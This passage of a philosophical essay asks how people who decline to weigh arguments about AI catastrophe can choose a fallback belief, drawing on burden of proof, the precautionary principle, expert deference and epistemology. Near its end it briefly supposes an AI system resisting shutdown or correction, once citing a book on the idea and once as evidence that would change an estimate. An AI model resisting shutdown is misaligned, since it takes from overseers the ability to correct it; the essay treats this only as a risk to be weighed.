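A well-known weakness of calculations like this is that anyone can make a demand look reasonable by threatening a large enough disaster. If a stranger says that everyone will die unless you give him your savings, even a one in a million chance that he is right comes to 8,000 expected deaths. Most people would refuse him without doing the sum. People who have set aside the arguments about AI can't say that its critics reason better than the stranger. They can only point out who is giving the warning, and that 5% or even 0.38% is much larger than one in a million.

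The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that the programme would cut the risk by a tenth, which a layperson can check no better than the risk itself. A precaution that did nothing wouldn't be worth funding however likely the layperson thought the risk was, and some precautions could make things worse.

### Who has to prove what

When people can't agree on how large a risk is, they argue about who bears the burden of proof. The side that bears it loses if neither side proves its case. For someone who declines to assess the arguments, neither side has proved its case, so the fallback depends on who bears the burden. This person should let AI development continue if the burden is on the people who warn about AI, and should want it stopped if the burden is on the developers.

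Cowen, Narayanan and Kapoor all put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Another argument for this is that it is much easier to imagine a disaster than to prove that one will never happen. A developer can test a system a million times without ruling out a failure the next time, so demanding complete proof of safety would amount to a ban.

On the other side, the developers create the risk, collect the profits and know most about their own systems. Other people would share the consequences of a catastrophe without having agreed to them, and nobody could undo the damage afterwards. Some industries already require companies to show that their products are safe. Since 1938, American drug companies have had to show regulators that new medicines are safe, and since 1962 they have also had to show that they work. Neither requirement demands certainty. Aviation regulators also accept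 a small chance of catastrophic failure, roughly one in a billion per flight hour for a given fault. Engineers can estimate such chances from tests and records of how parts fail, but nobody has an equally trusted method for AI catastrophe, so a developer could not show that it had met a standard of one in a billion, or even one in a thousand.

Americans seem to want proof that AI is safe more than they want a ban. Most people in the Future of Life Institute's survey supported a pause until AI is proven safe, which would put the burden of proof on developers. But when Eom and colleagues asked in the same month whether it is wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits, 49.5% disagreed and 26.5% agreed.

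The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting before the evidence is complete. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment from threats of serious or irreversible damage. This rules out only one excuse for doing nothing. In 1998, a group of scientists and activists at Wingspread in Wisconsin adopted a stronger version, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

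The main objection to the precautionary principle is that precautions carry risks too. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, many Americans avoided flying and drove instead. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths within a year. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each could cause serious harm.

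A pause in AI development could also lead to deaths. Suppose a one-year pause delayed medical advances that would have saved a million people. For someone who puts the risk of extinction at 2%, the pause would make up for those deaths if it lowered the risk to 1.9875%, a reduction of one part in 160. For someone who puts it at 1 in 30 million, even removing the risk would save only about 270 expected lives, so the pause would do far more harm than good. President Trump's objection that a slowdown would give China an advantage is also a claim that the precaution is dangerous.

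In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to meet the objection by limiting when the principle applies. He proposed that people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome if three conditions hold: they have no reliable probabilities, they care little about what they might gain beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could end in something unacceptable. A layperson with no opinion about AI catastrophe meets the first condition almost by definition. It is much less clear that the other two hold. A pause might not be the safe option if it would hand control of AI to a reckless government. And a patient with a fatal disease who hopes AI will help find a cure cares a great deal about the possible gains.

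## Whether choosing a fallback is itself an unexamined judgement

Someone who puts the burden of proof on AI developers has made a judgement, and so has someone who puts it on the people who want restrictions. Declining to assess the arguments about AI catastrophe did not make that judgement for either of them. A critic could say the same about every fallback, in an argument with five premises:

1. People who decline to assess the arguments still hold some attitude to AI catastrophe, or act on one.
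2. The available fallbacks give different answers.
3. Declining to assess the arguments does not select among the fallbacks.
4. Selecting one takes a judgement, either about AI or about who is reliable on AI.
5. The person has usually not examined that judgement.

The critic concludes that the person has moved the judgement rather than avoided it. For instance, a woman who declines to judge whether AI systems will seek power has still judged that AI researchers are the people to ask, or that the future will resemble the past. If the first four premises are true, she has made a judgement. Only the fifth concerns whether she has checked it, so if that premise alone is false, the argument still shows that she made one.

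### A fisherman and his boat

Premise 1 looks weakest for people whose choices have nothing to do with AI. A retired fisherman who doesn't vote, invest or give to charity behaves as if AI catastrophe were not worth considering. But he would behave the same way if he had no attitude to AI at all, and perhaps he has none.

However, the premise holds if the fisherman faces even one choice that depends on the answer. If he starts voting and a candidate promises to halt AI development, he will have to support that candidate or not. Suspending judgement wouldn't let him avoid the choice, since people with no opinion still act on habit and custom. If he never faces such a choice, the argument doesn't apply to him, and his opinion about AI risk hardly matters.

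An objection to premise 2 is that different answers don't have to lead to different actions. A cheap precaution, like the research programme in the earlier example, can be worth its cost whichever survey or forecast a person relies on.

This is a good reason not to choose a fallback until a decision requires it. But a precaution with large downsides, like the worldwide halt in the same example, is justified under some fallbacks and not others. People also have to compare the fallbacks to know whether they all lead to the same decision.

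### What distrust recommends

Premise 3 is more open to dispute, because a person's reason for declining might also help them choose a fallback. People who distrust their own reasoning could pick the fallback that requires the least reasoning. Having no opinion seems to require none, and keeping one's prior requires very little. Using a survey requires more, because the person has to find one, decide whether the respondents are experts, and choose between the median and the mean.

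A fallback that needs little reasoning can still be inaccurate, as a coin toss is. Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, imagines two devices for detecting some property, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Anyone who can use only one should use the more accurate one, even if the other "device" is their own eyes. The layperson is worse off, because nobody has measured how accurate the fallbacks are on AI catastrophe. Even a layperson who knew that their own assessment of the arguments was right only 60% of the time couldn't tell from that which fallback to use, or whether any fallback was more accurate than their own assessment.

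"The least reasoning" is also ambiguous. Keeping a prior takes no new reasoning, so it suits someone who wants to avoid further effort. But the person formed that prior with the same judgement they now distrust, partly from arguments they have forgotten, so almost any other fallback would be better if they want to keep their own judgement out of the matter.

A person who distrusts their own judgement of arguments about AI can rule out some fallbacks. For example, they shouldn't make their own forecast by extrapolating test scores. But several other fallbacks remain, and they lead to very different answers.

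### Choosing a surgeon

Patients who can't read a scan routinely choose surgeons, which suggests an objection to premise 4. Judging who is reliable may be so much easier than judging arguments that the two hardly belong in the same premise.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discusses how a novice can choose between two supposed experts who contradict each other. He compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime. The juror can find out whether each witness was there, and how good the witness's eyesight is, without having an opinion about who did it. Similarly, a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reasons to think the expert has good ones.

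Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could use. All five are easier to get about a surgeon than about someone who makes claims about AI catastrophe:

| Evidence | Choosing a surgeon | Choosing whom to believe about AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| How each expert answers the other | A patient can ask each surgeon about the other's advice | Debates are easy to find, but a practised debater may simply be better at debating |
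| Agreement from other experts | Further opinions often match | Experts disagree widely |
| Credentials and ratings by other experts | Licences and hospital posts | Winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, disagree with each other |
| Interests and biases | A surgeon may earn more by operating | Company employees may own shares, and safety researchers have built careers on the danger |
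| Track record | Earlier patients recovered or did not | Nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes |

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) doubts that novices can use such evidence to settle a lasting dispute, because interpreting the evidence also takes expertise. Drivers can tell that their new brake pads work, for instance, but this doesn't show that the mechanic was right to replace the old ones. Similarly, a company whose AI models work well has shown that it can build them, but not that it can tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

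In Levy's view, people mostly extend trust they already have. Viewers who trust a news channel trust the experts it invites, and viewers of a rival channel trust a different set. Both groups care about credentials, but they recognise credentials from different institutions. Levy grants that reminding people to check who pays an expert is sometimes useful, but he doesn't think such checks will help someone who trusts the wrong institutions to begin with.

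Even if Levy is too pessimistic, premise 4 holds, because an easy judgement is still a judgement. But the surgeon example makes the critic's conclusion less damaging. It is sensible for people to replace a judgement they make badly with one they make well, as patients do when they choose a surgeon instead of diagnosing themselves. This helps much less with AI catastrophe, mainly because people can't check anyone's track record.

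### Unexamined but justified

Levy thinks people usually extend their trust without thinking about it, which supports premise 5. However, a belief can be justified even if the person who holds it has never examined it. Most people have never tested their memory, yet they are justified in believing that they had toast for breakfast if they remember having it.

Two philosophical theories explain how this could be so. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces the best-known version to a 1979 paper by the same Goldman. On this view, someone who trusts AI researchers purely out of habit could be justified if trusting them usually leads to true beliefs.

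Epistemic conservatives hold that people can be justified in keeping a belief simply because they already have it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* describes several versions of this view, including Gilbert Harman's, in which people are justified in continuing to accept something as long as they have no special reason to give it up. For example, Harman thinks you can be justified in believing that India has more people than the United States even if you have forgotten where you learned it.

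Reliabilism helps a layperson less than it seems to. The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it, or that anyone could. One day it leads him to believe that the president is in New York. BonJour thought this belief was unjustified. Some reliabilists reply that we call a belief justified when it comes from a kind of process we have seen work, and clairvoyance isn't one. This reply doesn't help the layperson, because nobody has seen any fallback work on AI catastrophe.

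It is also unclear which process a reliabilist should assess, a difficulty known as the generality problem. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, expecting no change did well overall but badly on the questions about AI. A layperson who expects no AI catastrophe can accurately be described as using either a reliable process (expecting no change) or an unreliable one (expecting no change in AI).

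Conservatism best justifies keeping a fallback when the person has never noticed that they had a choice. Suppose a scientist believes one explanation of some data and then discovers another that fits equally well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says she should become less sure of the first, and less sure again with each further rival. Someone who learns that other fallbacks were available, each about as defensible as their own, is in a similar position and now has the "special reason" that Harman's rule mentions.

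David Christensen's example of a coin raises another problem for the conservative. If I flip a coin and decide, without seeing how it lands, to believe that it came up tails, holding the belief does nothing to justify it. A critic of Christensen replies that the person once had good grounds for the belief about India and has forgotten them, but never had any for the belief about the coin. That seems right, but people can't always tell which kind of belief they have. A man who has always felt that AI will be fine may not remember whether he got this from a well-informed teacher or a cartoon.

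Premise 5 may therefore be true even if the person has done nothing wrong. An unexamined fallback could be justified, but the person can't tell whether it is without examining it.

### Whether to study the arguments at all

One remedy would be to study the arguments about AI after all. Some philosophers think this would make most people's beliefs worse.

Huemer considers three strategies for a publicly debated issue: adopting the view of most experts, suspending judgement, or assessing the evidence for yourself. He compares recommending the third to telling a friend with chronic stomach pains to ignore the doctors and diagnose himself. If the experts agree and you reach the same view by studying the evidence, you have gained nothing. If you reach a different view, you are probably mistaken. If the experts disagree even after years of work, you have little reason to trust your own answer.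 Huemer concludes that laypeople should believe the experts where they agree and suspend judgement where they don't.

The implication for AI depends on which question the layperson asks. Most respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave catastrophe a low probability, so a layperson who asked them whether it will probably happen should believe that it probably won't. But if the layperson asked whether the chance is above 5%, the respondents would split roughly in half, and under Huemer's rule, the layperson should suspend judgement. The layperson would then believe that catastrophe is improbable but have no view on *how* improbable, which they would need to know before supporting an expensive precaution.

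Huemer is wary of combining the experts' opinions with your own impression, because your impression should count for less than a typical expert's and people tend to give their own too much weight. He allows an exception when the issue isn't very difficult and many of the experts are too biased to think about it properly. Someone might say that AI researchers who own shares in AI companies are biased in this way. But they would need a reason to think ordinary people are less biased, and finding one means judging the experts, as premise 4 implies.

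Another objection to Huemer's rule of following the experts is that most philosophers recommend thinking for yourself, so a layperson who follows the rule should apparently do that instead. Huemer replies that he is addressing the philosophers, who could pass his conclusion on to everyone else once he has convinced them. Until then, laypeople who follow his rule still seem to have a reason to reject it.

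In 2006 Levy went further than Huemer in one respect. He argued that people have no duty to gather evidence on both sides of a moral or political controversy that requires special expertise, because doing so is more likely to worsen their beliefs than improve them. They should instead adopt the views of experts who are also morally wise. Millar writes in *Epistemic Obligations of the Laity* that Levy also thought people should avoid material that contradicts their existing beliefs.

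A layperson who followed this advice would adopt the wise experts' beliefs about AI or, without such experts to guide them, keep the beliefs they already had. A reader who admires Yudkowsky and a reader who laughs at him would each avoid the books the other reads and keep their opinion. Either could look for a wise expert, but they would probably pick different ones. Simpson and Handfield accuse Levy's later work of requiring uncritical deference to apparent experts. In *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, Levy (2025) replies that they have badly mischaracterised his view.

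Millar defends a narrower rule, that laypeople should avoid material denying a clear expert consensus on a scientific issue, whatever they already believe. Under this rule, a climate sceptic should read climate scientists and avoid other sceptics, the reverse of what Levy's 2006 rule implies. Experts have no clear consensus on the probability of AI catastrophe, so Millar's rule leaves laypeople free to read both sides. Millar explicitly limits the rule to what people read, so it doesn't settle what they should believe afterwards.

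The psychological research that Millar cites also suggests that declining is harder than it sounds. In one study, people read a story, and some were then told that its author had made it up. The story influenced both groups' beliefs on related matters equally. Someone who listens to an argument about AI and decides to give it no weight may still be influenced by it.

Hein Duijf is more hopeful about listening to both sides. He argues that open-mindedness often improves people's beliefs if they are even mildly competent at judging sources and what those sources tell them. People who decline to assess arguments about AI doubt that they have even this much competence, though some of them may be underestimating themselves.

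Thomas Kwa, who chose a career in AI safety, made a similar objection on the Effective Altruism Forum. He accepts that declining to assess an argument is often wise, but thinks people who take this too far distrust their own reasoning merely because others with superficially similar beliefs disagree. By that reasoning, he argues, they should also think there is a one in three chance that they are asleep, and give Christianity a credence of 31.1%, Islam 24.9% and Hinduism 15.2%, which are roughly these religions' shares of the world's population.

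The objection works against people who decline in every field, but Alexander declines only in a few where he has reason to distrust himself. Kwa's alternative is to find a way of thinking that leads to the truth more often than average. He believes that the people who work on AI risk have one, because they think about the question for a long time and invite criticism. He may be right, but he is one of those people, and outsiders would want to check his judgement about who is reliable on AI before relying on it.

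### Ignoring only one side

Some people who say they don't judge arguments about AI are judging them selectively. Imagine a dentist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and leaves the subject to others. She ignores a book which argues that a capable system would resist being switched off. But she nods when a colleague remarks that people also panicked about the millennium bug, and she agrees when her brother says AI is only software.

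She has accepted two arguments. Her colleague argues that earlier warnings about computers were false, so this one probably is too. Even the first claim is disputable, since programmers spent years fixing the millennium bug before it could do much damage. Her brother argues a version of the claim that we can always turn AI off, which specialists dispute.

The dentist's son also says he has no view on the arguments. He dismisses every reassurance as company propaganda, but he is impressed by the remark that humans wiped out less intelligent species, and by the fact that some people building AI are frightened of it. The remark about species is an argument from analogy, so it is one of the arguments he says he has no view on. The builders' fear is testimony, and he can consistently accept it without assessing arguments, as long as he also takes into account the builders who aren't frightened.

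Suppose for illustration that the son also started at 5%, and that the four considerations are independent. The two alarming ones deserve likelihood ratios of 3 and 2, and the two reassuring ones deserve 1/3 and 1/2:

| Considerations accepted | Odds of catastrophe | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| All four | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Only the reassuring two (the dentist) | 1 to 114 | 0.9% |
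| Only the alarming two (her son) | 6 to 19 | 24% |

These ratios cancel out exactly, which real ones would not. But the example shows how two people with the same prior and the same stated policy can end up with estimates that differ by a factor of more than 25, even though each might sincerely claim to have assessed nothing.

This is easy to miss, because a short argument doesn't sound like an argument. Readers expect a 300-page book to try to persuade them and are on guard, but they hardly notice a four-word remark at lunch. Repetition makes the remark more convincing. In an experiment Millar describes, people read the same statement three times over two weeks and then judged it probably or certainly true almost 70% of the time, although the researchers had warned them that the source was unreliable. Many people have heard far more than three times that computers only do what we tell them.

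A person may have a good reason to trust one side less, such as the poor record of doom forecasts or the profit companies make when people feel reassured. But someone who discounts a side for such a reason has judged it unreliable. They should be willing to defend that judgement, and can't claim to have stayed out of the debate.

### Choosing the rule before the answer

A layperson can examine a fallback without becoming an expert on AI. One way is to choose the fallback before seeing what it implies about AI. Some scientists publish their method of analysis before they collect data, so that they can't pick whichever method gives the result they wanted. A layperson could write down "the median answer in the largest recent survey of AI researchers that asks for a probability" before looking it up.

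The rule has to be specific. Someone who writes only "what the experts think" can still choose between a survey's median and its much higher mean depending on whether they hoped for a low or high number. People who already know the figures could ask a friend who doesn't know them to make that choice.

The rule should also give tolerable results in other disputes, including some where the answer is now known. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. People who ignored every warning of an unprecedented disaster would have been right about Ehrlich but wrong about the chemists who warned in 1974 that gases from spray cans could damage the ozone layer. People who believed every scientist with an alarming forecast would have been right to believe the chemists, but they would have believed Ehrlich too. Two cases prove very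 little, so a careful person would make a longer list, and would finish it before checking how the rule performs.

Another version of this test is to imagine a stranger using the rule. Huemer describes an undergraduate who has taken a critical thinking course, carefully studied a question in moral philosophy and reached a conclusion. Few of the student's teachers would adopt that conclusion just because the student had reached it, so Huemer asks why the student should trust it. A layperson who wouldn't accept a stranger's hunch about AI can likewise ask why they should trust their own prior.

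Finally, people should be able to say what would change their answer in either direction. Someone who follows a survey should change their estimate if the next round's median is 1% or 20%. Someone who expects things to continue as they are might agree to reconsider if an AI system kept running for a month after its owners tried to shut it down. A worried person might agree to relax if much more capable systems spent ten years in ordinary use without ever resisting correction. A person whose mind nothing would change has a firm conviction about AI and should defend it as one.

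Two careful people could pass all of these tests with different rules, one accepting the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the other accepting the AI researchers' estimate of 5%.
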